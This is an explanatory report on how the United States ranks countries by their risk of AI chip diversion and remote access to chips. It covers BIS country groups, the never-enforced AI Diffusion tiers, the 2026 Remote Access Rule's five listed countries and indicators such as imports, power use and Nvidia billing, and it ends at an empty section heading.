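# Ranking countries by their risk of AI chip diversion and unauthorised frontier AI training

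## What is being ranked, and what counts as unauthorised?

Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies link by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China and some other countries, mainly because those countries' armed forces and intelligence services could use the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. But a buyer in a permitted country can send chips on to a barred one, and a customer in Beijing can remotely use chips in a Malaysian data centre. So governments and researchers now sort third countries by their risk of such diversion or remote use. The results include official lists with legal consequences, as well as numerical scores from research institutes that have no legal force.

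The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the newest official list of diversion risks, which names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This Remote Access Rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a country or user that the export rules bar, and it is only one of the things a country ranking might measure.

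### Three risks, often one score

In a diversion case, a trading company in a permitted country orders servers, claims that it will use them itself, and ships them to a buyer who could not have ordered them directly. A country is attractive for diversion mostly because of its trade conditions, such as busy ports, many resellers, easy company registration, and customs officers who rarely open crates.

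With remote access, a barred company rents time on chips that stay where they are, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, distinguishes between two ways Chinese companies could get round the earlier controls: buying chips through third parties and renting foreign data centres that had acquired their chips lawfully.

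A local company, or the government itself, might train a very large model without any authority's approval, using chips it bought with all the required permits. Unauthorised training can therefore happen without a smuggler or a barred customer. The risk depends on how much computing power is in one place, whether there is electricity to run it, and whether the state would notice such a run and want to stop it.

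These risks can reinforce each other, since a diverted chip may well end up in an unapproved training cluster, but a country can rate high on one and low on another. A trading hub with no large data centres could rate very high for diversion and close to zero for a large training run, while a country with honest customs officers and enormous data centres could be the reverse. Averaging the risks into one score would place both countries near the middle, and a reader could not tell which problem to expect in each.

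BIS treats diversion and remote access separately. WilmerHale explains that chips going to the five listed countries need a licence because of their destination, regardless of their use. The control on data centres applies worldwide and depends on who the customers are. A data centre in Norway with a large Chinese tenant could fall under it, though Norway is not on any list of diversion hubs. Neither control limits the size of a training run as such.

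### What US export law covers

In this field, "unauthorised" usually means "without a licence that US law requires", so the US concepts come first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* contains the basic definitions and sets out the scope of the US export regulations.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If an item passes through Singapore on its way to China, the law treats the shipment as an export to China. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. For example, a firm in Texas makes an export when it sends a server full of H100s to a company in Kuala Lumpur. If the Malaysian company sends the server on to Shenzhen, it makes a re-export and needs a US licence, even though the company is not American and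 the server is already outside the United States. If it instead sells the server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, it makes an in-country transfer, which also needs a licence.

The end user is the person or company abroad that finally receives and uses the item, as distinct from the purchaser, the freight forwarder or any other middleman. In many transactions these are different parties, so a diverter can name one end user in the paperwork and send the chips to another.

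BIS bars or restricts sales to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treats a company the same way if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in one of those places. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that without this test, a firm from a country of concern could buy through a foreign subsidiary or branch. The rule therefore treats a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing as Chinese. It is less clear how far up and across a buyer's corporate structure a seller must look. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), reads the new rule's notes on customer checks as extending the test from ownership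 to control, which would bring in companies that a Chinese firm directs without owning.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim jurisdiction over chips made abroad. TSMC fabricates the H100 in Taiwan, and a chip could go from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. It is still subject to US law if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a listed category of advanced chips and computers, and it must come directly from specified technology or software under US jurisdiction, or from a plant whose essential equipment derives from such US technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the item may have no American content; it is enough that the machine that made it has an American design. For advanced AI chips, the rule covers every destination in the world. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026 when it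 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier system of country tiers that it never enforced, as Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An H100 is subject to US export regulations wherever it is, but not every sale needs a US licence. BIS explicitly warns against confusing "subject to the regulations" with "needs a licence". Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the end user and the end use. The country lists settle the destination part of that question.

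### Unauthorised by whom?

What counts as unauthorised has changed even within US law. Until recently, WilmerHale and others could cite BIS's advice that a company supplying computing capacity was not exporting anything, since it sent the user no commodity, software or technology. Now a data centre needs a licence if it gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power). BIS requires this because it treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips do not move.

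It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all of this. WilmerHale points out that the agency had itself backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing, which Congress has not passed. BIS also maintains that an older rule already covered some rentals, for example where a Chinese company was the remote user of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that it is inviting companies in breach to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". It is therefore still uncertain whether some rentals in 2024 and 2025 were violations, and anyone coding cases as lawful or unlawful for a dataset has to decide whether to accept BIS's position.

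The rules have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The same model of chip could now be in Shanghai either under licence or through smuggling.

The host country's law applies separately from US rules, and BIS says that complying with one does not excuse a breach of the other. In Malaysia, for example, the trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Once that duty is in force, an operator with no Chinese customers could comply with US rules and still break Malaysian rules by not disclosing its imports. An operator that disclosed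 everything to the Malaysian government but rented most of its chips to a Beijing company could comply with Malaysian rules and still break US ones.

A proposed international agreement would give "unauthorised" another meaning. No treaty in force caps the size of a training run, but one could require approval for any run above a set number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations, counted over the whole of training). An American company training on American soil could violate such an agreement without breaking any export rule, while a Chinese company could train a small model on smuggled chips and stay under the threshold. The closest equivalent in US export law was a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As late as April 2026, BIS still claimed jurisdiction in its regulations over certain weights that a foreign data centre had produced on controlled chips. Holland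 & Knight list that control among the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS removed in November.

Whether a training run is unauthorised depends on which rule is applied. A Chinese company's run in a rented Malaysian data centre might lack a US licence, meet all Malaysian requirements, and fall below any cap a treaty would plausibly set.

### From TPP to a training run

Export rules count TPP, and proposals about training count FLOP. Getting from one to the other takes a little arithmetic.

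A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The faster (SXM) version of the H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Twelve million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives about 750, a difference due to rounding. The AI Diffusion Rule's cap for most countries was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which matches CSIS's figure.

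To get the total work, multiply speed by time. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed, and let the run last 90 days (7.776 million seconds):

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for each H100.

| Cluster | Number of H100s | Work done in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | about 760 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
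| 790 million TPP | about 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The calculation assumes that every chip works on the same job for the full 90 days, with no breakdowns, over a network fast enough to sustain 40% utilisation at both sizes. These conditions would be hard to meet with 50,000 chips, and harder still if the chips arrived in small smuggled batches. The calculation also assumes 16-bit arithmetic throughout. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit might get up to twice as much computation from the same hardware. The total FLOP is proportional to each input, so halving the utilisation would halve the total.

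The main difference between the two measures is that TPP is a rate, so it doesn't reflect how long anyone uses the chips. A tenant who kept 12 million TPP busy for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the figure in the table, but the TPP that BIS counts would not change. Even so, at the same utilisation, that tenant would need about 16 years to match what the 50,000-chip cluster does in 90 days.

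### Who uses a ranking, and for what

Licensing officers at BIS decide whether to approve a particular shipment, starting from a default that depends on the country. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), they presume denial for most transactions that involve D:5 countries or Macau, and approval for the United Arab Emirates and for destinations in groups D:1 and D:4. They review applications for the five listed countries case by case. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that in these reviews officers weigh how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. An index could in principle inform these judgements, which bear far more on diversion than on training runs.

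Chip sellers have to decide whether to ship and how hard to question the buyer first. A ranking can at best help them choose where to spend their investigators' time. They cannot use it to skip the questions in "safe" countries, because the data-centre control applies everywhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the seller has a red flag to resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight take the harsher view that BIS will presume the seller knew of the prohibited use.

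Banks face a similar choice when they decide whether to lend against a data centre or process a payment for servers. US rules forbid them to finance a controlled item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Banks see invoices and account holders but hardly ever the chips, which makes a country score attractive as a quick first filter. The filter is crude, because it will flag an honest Malaysian operator and pass a shell company in a country with a good reputation.

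Treaty designers would use a ranking to decide which states must join before an agreement is worth having, and where inspectors should go first. The chips already installed in a country matter more to them than its record on re-exports, because a state that legally imported 50,000 H100s could start a very large training run without importing any more.

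## How has the United States sorted countries by diversion risk?

Most of the lists that licensing officers start from predate AI chips. A chart in an annex to BIS's regulations sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups. Broadly, the A groups contain countries whose governments cooperate with the United States on export controls, and the D groups contain countries about which it has a specific concern. Six of these groups matter for AI chips.

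| Group | Basis for membership | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods (with a few exceptions) | Chip designers based here face fewer checks at the factory |
| A:5 | Close partners, to which exporters can send many sensitive goods without an individual licence | Exempts a country from the D-group licence |
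| A:6 | Partners with a narrower version of that privilege | Exempts a country from the D-group licence |
| D:1 | National security concerns | Licence needed, approval presumed |
| D:4 | Concerns about missile technology | Licence needed, approval presumed |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | Licence needed, denial presumed for most chips |

A country can be in several groups at once. Israel, for instance, has long been in A:6 as a partner and in D:4 because of missile technology. According to A&O Shearman, the BIS licence requirement on AI chips for D:1, D:4 and D:5 exempts any country that is also in partner group A:5 or A:6.

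BIS did not design any of these groups to measure chip diversion. A country is in D:5 because the United States restricts arms sales to it, so Haiti is in the same group as China. Singapore is in A:6, which means the United States has been willing to trust its government with fairly sensitive goods, but that is weak evidence about whether the many trading companies registered there can be trusted.

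### The October 2023 extension

The first chip controls, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that it also had to control exports to countries through which China might get chips, and it used its existing country groups to do so. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to D:1, D:4 and the rest of D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6. The requirement for China as a whole stayed in place (National Law Review, 2023).

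From 2023, exports of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed licences because both countries were in group D:4, and exports to Vietnam needed them because it was in D:1. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS now considers the main diversion risks, were in none of the three D groups. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, for example, could still buy H100s without a US official reviewing the order first.

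Where BIS required a licence for D:1 and D:4 countries, it presumed approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Requiring a licence mainly gave officers the buyer's name and intended use before the chips left. BIS was also controlling individual companies at the same time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS added 13 Chinese chip developers to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence.

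### The three tiers of January 2025

With the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS ranked all countries on one scale instead of singling out groups of concern. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule began with a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any country. BIS then made exceptions, and a country's tier depended on which ones its companies could use.

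In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered much more than smuggling. It argued that more capable AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance, but could also bring large economic and social benefits if approved organisations ran them under secure conditions. BIS therefore had to judge both whether chips sent to a country would stay there and whether the US government was content for advanced AI to develop there.

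**The exempt allies.** The top tier had 18 members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based and ultimately headquartered in these places could import chips without a licence or a cap. BIS said that these governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced US technology, and that firms there were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The second reason has little to do with diversion, and it may help explain why the tier was so much smaller than A:5. Poland and Portugal, for example, are NATO members and were in A:5, but were not in the top tier.

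BIS defined the barred tier as Macau plus the countries in D:5. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count of 22 countries in D:5 in November 2026. Adding Macau brings the tier to 23. Hong Kong isn't counted separately because BIS treats it as part of China. D:5 changes when the United States imposes or lifts an arms embargo, so the total in January 2025 may have been slightly different.

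All other countries were in the middle tier, which was capped. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts this tier at approximately 120 countries, which looks too low. Subtracting the United States, 17 of the allies (Taiwan is not a UN member) and the 22 countries in D:5 from the UN's 193 members leaves 153. The tier included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Malaysia and Brazil, which have very different export-control systems.

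Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. BIS did not scale the caps to population, electricity supply or the number of chips a country already had, so Poland and Malaysia had the same cap.

### How companies could go around the caps

The country cap was less of a limit than it looks, because BIS left three routes outside it.

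| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Most buyers in the middle tier | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, about 1,700 H100s |
| National authorisation | An approved company with headquarters outside the barred tier | About 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027 |
| Universal authorisation | An approved company with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies | 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and 7% in any one country there |

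A middle-tier country could have held more than its cap of 50,000 H100s, because chips installed by companies with universal or national authorisation did not count towards the cap. For example, an American cloud company with universal authorisation and a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and Malaysia's whole cap would still have been available to other buyers. (An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.) A single company with a national authorisation could eventually have installed more than six times the cap.

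There is a reasonable argument for capping sales to unknown buyers while letting known ones grow. The number of chips a country loses to diversion is roughly the number it imports multiplied by the share that leaks. A cap limits imports, and security conditions on approved companies are supposed to reduce leakage. For example, if 10% of chips leaked from miscellaneous buyers and 1% from a closely inspected cloud company, 5,000 of the 50,000 chips sold to the miscellaneous buyers would be lost, compared with 700 of the 70,000 sold to the cloud company. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published reliable leakage rates by type of buyer.

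The argument is much weaker for small orders. Thirty buyers importing 1,700 H100s each would receive 51,000 in total, again about a whole country's cap, and BIS would have examined these buyers least. A smuggler who can register one trading company can usually register several. BIS was later much stricter about small quantities. Its 2026 control on data centres with Chinese customers has a threshold of 12 million TPP, less than half of what one small buyer could have imported in a year under the 2025 exception.

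A company's headquarters and security record would often have mattered more than the tier of the country where it built. The tiers determined how companies without special status were treated.

### Eighteen months without a working list

Exporters never had to comply with the tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave them 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025, and an extra eight months for three of the more demanding conditions on data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), industry and allied governments had protested against the tiers, and just before the May deadline the agency announced that it would replace the rule and that its enforcement officials were to ignore it. Because the caps never took effect in practice, there is no evidence on whether they would have reduced diversion.

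The rule's text nevertheless stayed in the regulations. In early 2026, a seller with an order from a Malaysian company would have found both a worldwide licence requirement and an announcement that it would not be enforced. BIS clarified that certain older chip controls still applied (National Law Review, 2026), but Morrison Foerster describe continuing uncertainty about the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance.

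For most of this period, the agency advised sellers about suspicious buyers but did not issue a new list of suspicious countries. WorldECR (2025) reports that the agency's May 2025 guidance identified eleven behavioural red flags, or features of a customer or transaction that could indicate diversion. But the guidance was partly a response to concerns about particular places. WorldECR mentions mounting concern about routes through Southeast Asia and an April warning from Singapore's government to companies that might use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls.

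In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft of a new licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS still had no replacement for the tiers, ten months after promising one. In January it had loosened its policy on some chips for China itself.

### A separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates

The next change came in July 2026, when BIS published a final rule titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations". The Emirates had needed a licence since 2023 as a member of D:4. A&O Shearman now lists the country separately from D:4 when describing who needs a licence, which suggests that the July rule gave it its own category.

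Officers presume approval for licence applications covering the Emirates, as they do for D:4 countries. According to Holland & Knight, transactions with the Emirates that involve only certain preapproved entities don't need a licence.

BIS may have concluded that the risk of diversion through the Emirates had fallen. The Emirati government could have offered better security or closer inspection in return for access, and a risk assessment can legitimately take such promises into account. But "favorable treatment" is diplomatic language, and the US government had other reasons to want chips to go there, since the two governments had announced a plan in May 2025 for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Outsiders can't tell from the rule's title how much of the change reflects lower risk and how much reflects the value of the relationship. Any attempt to use official lists as data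 has the same problem, because a country's position reflects both what US officials believe about diversion and what they want from its government.

### The five countries listed in November 2026

In the Remote Access Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the 2023 groups and added five countries by name: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These countries now need a licence because, according to BIS, they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Later in the rule, BIS describes them as destinations with "an unacceptable risk of diversion".

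Calling a risk higher than normal is different from calling it unacceptable. The first claim requires a normal level and a way to measure departures from it. The measure could be the number of known diversion cases, the share of imported chips that disappear, or the number of chips that reach China. Malaysia might look bad on the first measure because it imports so many chips, but average on the second. Whether a risk is unacceptable also depends on how much risk Washington will tolerate from that country. BIS could therefore believe that two countries have the same risk and, without contradicting itself, find the risk unacceptable in only one of them.

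Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the detailed accounts by A&O Shearman and National Law Review gives a score, weights or cut-off that would show how BIS reached either judgement. BIS does say that officers reviewing a licence application weigh the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS. It presents these as criteria for licences, not for the list. Officers will weigh Thailand's export controls when a Thai applicant seeks a licence, but the applicant will not learn whether those controls were the reason Thailand was listed.

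The Secretary of Commerce may also add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A designation can therefore bypass the State Department, where diplomatic objections would most likely come up. Commerce's role in choosing the original five countries is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and doesn't name any of the five countries.

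A recipient in one of the five countries needs no licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) gives the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples. In return, whoever ships or transfers the chips must report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

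So two data centres in Johor that rely on the same port and customs officers can face different rules. One owned by Microsoft can receive chips once the seller has completed some paperwork, while one owned by a Malaysian or French company has to wait for the US government to decide on a licence. Buyers with a Chinese parent already needed a licence before November, so the new requirement mainly affects local companies and foreign companies that are neither American nor Chinese.

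The exemption makes sense if American owners lose fewer chips, perhaps because US prosecutors can reach them more easily. BIS will at least learn from the monthly reports where large numbers of chips went. National Law Review's list of what the reports contain includes product names and quantities but no serial numbers, so an inspector who found 900 H100s where there should be 1,000 would need other records to work out which 100 were missing.

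Licensing officers presume approval for D:1 and D:4 countries but not for the five. An application to send chips to a D:1 country therefore now starts from a better position than one for Singapore, even though D:1 exists because of national security concerns. American-owned buyers, however, are better placed in the five, because BIS describes the headquarters exemption only for those countries. The practical difference could be small if officers approve most applications for Singapore, but it is too early for licensing figures to show whether they do.

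The table compares the successive systems for a buyer with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese customers, except in the row for China.

| Destination | From October 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | Exempt ally | No licence |
| Poland | No licence | Capped | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence | Capped | Licence, case by case; American-owned recipients exempt |
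| United Arab Emirates | Licence, approval presumed | Capped | Licence, approval presumed; some preapproved entities exempt |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4 (and not in A:5, A:6 or D:5) | Licence, approval presumed | Capped | Licence, approval presumed |
| China | Licence, denial presumed | Barred | Licence, denial presumed for most chips; case by case for some less powerful ones |

Poland and Malaysia started in the same position and shared a tier in January 2025, but the United States now treats them very differently. BIS has published nothing to show that a change in either country's record led to this.

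Listing a country also affects its chip designers, even those that import no chips. A foundry such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so need tight control, unless someone shows otherwise. According to National Law Review, BIS has removed two of the ways to rebut this presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries or in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. A Singaporean start-up that designs an advanced chip for another purpose will generally need approved or authorised status before a foundry can treat the chip as not meant for data centres.

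BIS uses another list of countries for authorised status. Holland & Knight report that only designers headquartered in country groups A:1 or A:5 or in Taiwan can qualify. This excludes designers from Israel, even though Israel is not on the diversion list. Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

Commerce also intends to watch for any country, listed or not, that tolerates evasion of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports, requiring new licences for advanced chips, or downgrading the country's status in the US export-control system. For Singapore, a downgrade could mean losing its place in A:6, which would affect many goods other than chips. Commerce can also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

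BIS's summary gives no test for when a government is tolerating evasion. Chips could be smuggled out of a country because its customs service lacks the staff to inspect shipments, or because a ministry knows about a smuggling ring and doesn't act. Import restrictions might persuade the ministry to act, but they wouldn't fix the staff shortage.

### Why is Brazil on the list?

Readers can guess at the evidence for the Southeast Asian countries. WorldECR reports that by May 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case involving suspected shipments of Nvidia chips to Malaysia. US officials were also investigating at that time whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips. Brazil, by contrast, is far from these routes and belongs to two of the main international export-control arrangements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

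The US government gives the same public explanation for all five countries. *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (Diario de Pernambuco, 2026) describes it as an above-normal risk that technology will reach countries or entities of concern, such as China. Karen Freifeld reports a more specific aim in *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (C-Level Folha, 2026), which is to keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips to train their models. Neither explanation refers to a specific event in Brazil.

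The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains Brazil's inclusion, and suggests that the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok, the video platform created by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans a very large data centre there. This is a newsletter's inference, and no US official has confirmed it, but it fits the timing and the stated aim better than any known smuggling route does.

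It also fits the way the rule works. If ByteDance bought the chips itself, it would need a US licence anywhere in the world, because its headquarters are in China. If a Brazilian company bought them and ran the data centre on TikTok's behalf, the worldwide control on data centres with Chinese customers might apply. But that control excludes computing power used only to recommend products or content, and recommending videos is a large part of what TikTok does. The five-country licence has no such exclusion, so once BIS listed Brazil, the Brazilian company would have to apply for a licence whatever the chips were for.

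If Pecém is the reason, Brazil is on a list of diversion risks because a Chinese company might use a building there in future, while the Southeast Asian countries are listed at least partly because chips may already have gone missing. Past smuggling cases would then be the wrong evidence for judging whether Brazil belongs on the list. The Brazilian government can ask BIS to explain the listing or to remove Brazil during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

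## Which facts about a country indicate that it may be a diversion point?

BIS has not explained how it chose the five listed countries, so outsiders who want to check the list have to decide which facts about a country to collect. The facts they could collect fall into five groups.

| Group | What an analyst would measure | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Installed chips, data-centre power, chip imports compared with local demand | Customs statistics, company filings, electricity suppliers, investment agencies |
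| Trade position | Transshipment, free zones, trade with China | Port and customs statistics |
| Law | Permits for chips that leave, disclosure duties for data centres | Statutes, directives, ministry guidance |
| Enforcement | Customs capacity, seizures, prosecutions, US inspections | Customs announcements, court records, BIS |
| Demand and alignment | Share of capacity rented to Chinese firms, willingness to enforce US controls | Operators, ministers' statements, trade agreements |

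These indicators are all indirect, because nobody can count smuggled chips as they leave. Malaysia and Singapore are good test cases because both have been under US scrutiny since early 2025, and their ministers have had to answer detailed questions in public.

### Volume

The basic method is to subtract the number of chips in a country's data centres from the number it has imported, though both numbers are hard to get. If a country has imported 50,000 H100s and its data centres contain 30,000, the other 20,000 are in storage or abroad.

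Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* explains, so no ministry has licence applications to consult.

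Customs statistics are an imperfect substitute. An analyst can compare the servers Taiwan reports sending to Malaysia with those Malaysia reports receiving, and treat a large gap as a warning. But tariff codes group AI servers with other computers, and gaps can have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, and a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is counted in different years. Smugglers also misdeclare their goods. Outlook India reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had allegedly declared as electronic components. If they had got through under that description, the trade data would not have recorded any servers leaving.

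A sudden rise in imports is easier to see. Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025) reports that chip shipments to Malaysia surged despite the government's promises to examine imports more closely, and that the surge drew Washington's attention. But a building boom would also raise imports. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A fall in imports can also mislead. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* mentions that, after the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Imports could therefore drop at the end of 2026 without any improvement in Malaysia's own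 controls.

Electricity is attractive as a measure because a large data centre cannot hide its power use. Suppose that an H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts. Two published figures for Malaysia then give wildly different answers:

| Published figure | Power | H100s it could run, if nothing else used the power |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.4 GW | about 1 million |
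| Maximum demand of all 117 data centres | 23.5 GW | about 17 million |

Johari's figure, the larger one, is the power the sites could eventually draw. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects had begun operating by November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Even the smaller figure includes ordinary cloud computing. If a fifth of the 1.4 GW went to AI chips, the estimate would fall to 200,000. Operators also reserve power they don't use. Johari gave the example of a data centre that books 100 megawatts and draws 50. The Vanguard USA cites the technology site Tom's Hardware, which argues that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many AI chips a site contains from its power consumption alone.

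Power data are more useful for checking a single tenant. A company that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts when they are busy. If it draws only one megawatt month after month, an inspector has a good reason to visit. Such a check might catch companies like those Johari described, which he said rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them without using them locally (*Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*). It would still produce false alarms, since a tenant waiting for a network or a customer also draws very little power.

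### Why Nvidia's Singapore revenue is a poor indicator

Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore in a quarterly statement from late 2024, second only to the United States. That looks like far more than local demand in a city-state with limited land and power, and US lawmakers singled out Singapore when they asked for tighter licensing.

Nvidia's Singapore revenue figure records sales billed to Singapore, wherever the products are shipped. If an American cloud company buys $100 million of servers through its Singapore subsidiary for a data centre in Ohio, Nvidia counts the sale as Singapore revenue, even though the servers travel from a factory in Taiwan to Ohio without passing through Singapore customs. In January 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* that the company's filings report "bill to" locations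 and that many customers use Singapore entities to buy products for the United States and other Western countries.

Nvidia has an interest in that explanation, but the Singapore government's checks support it. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports a February 2025 parliamentary answer by Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, who said that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and were mostly for large companies and the government. The billing figure of 22% would therefore overstate Singapore's chip imports more than twentyfold.

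A rise in a country's share of Nvidia's revenue is no more reliable a sign of diversion than a high share. Singapore's share rose from 8.5% in fiscal 2024 to 18.14% in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. Tighter controls on China may explain the rise, but so could a few large cloud companies moving their purchasing departments to Singapore, or companies that already bought through Singapore increasing their purchases faster than Nvidia's other customers.

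A diverter can order chips through a respectable company in one country without having a warehouse there. High billings suggest that a country has many companies through which someone could place such an order, and that its police could question their directors. But the total does not distinguish a shell company from Microsoft's purchasing office, and Nvidia's explanation does not break down the billed hardware by final destination.

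### Trade position

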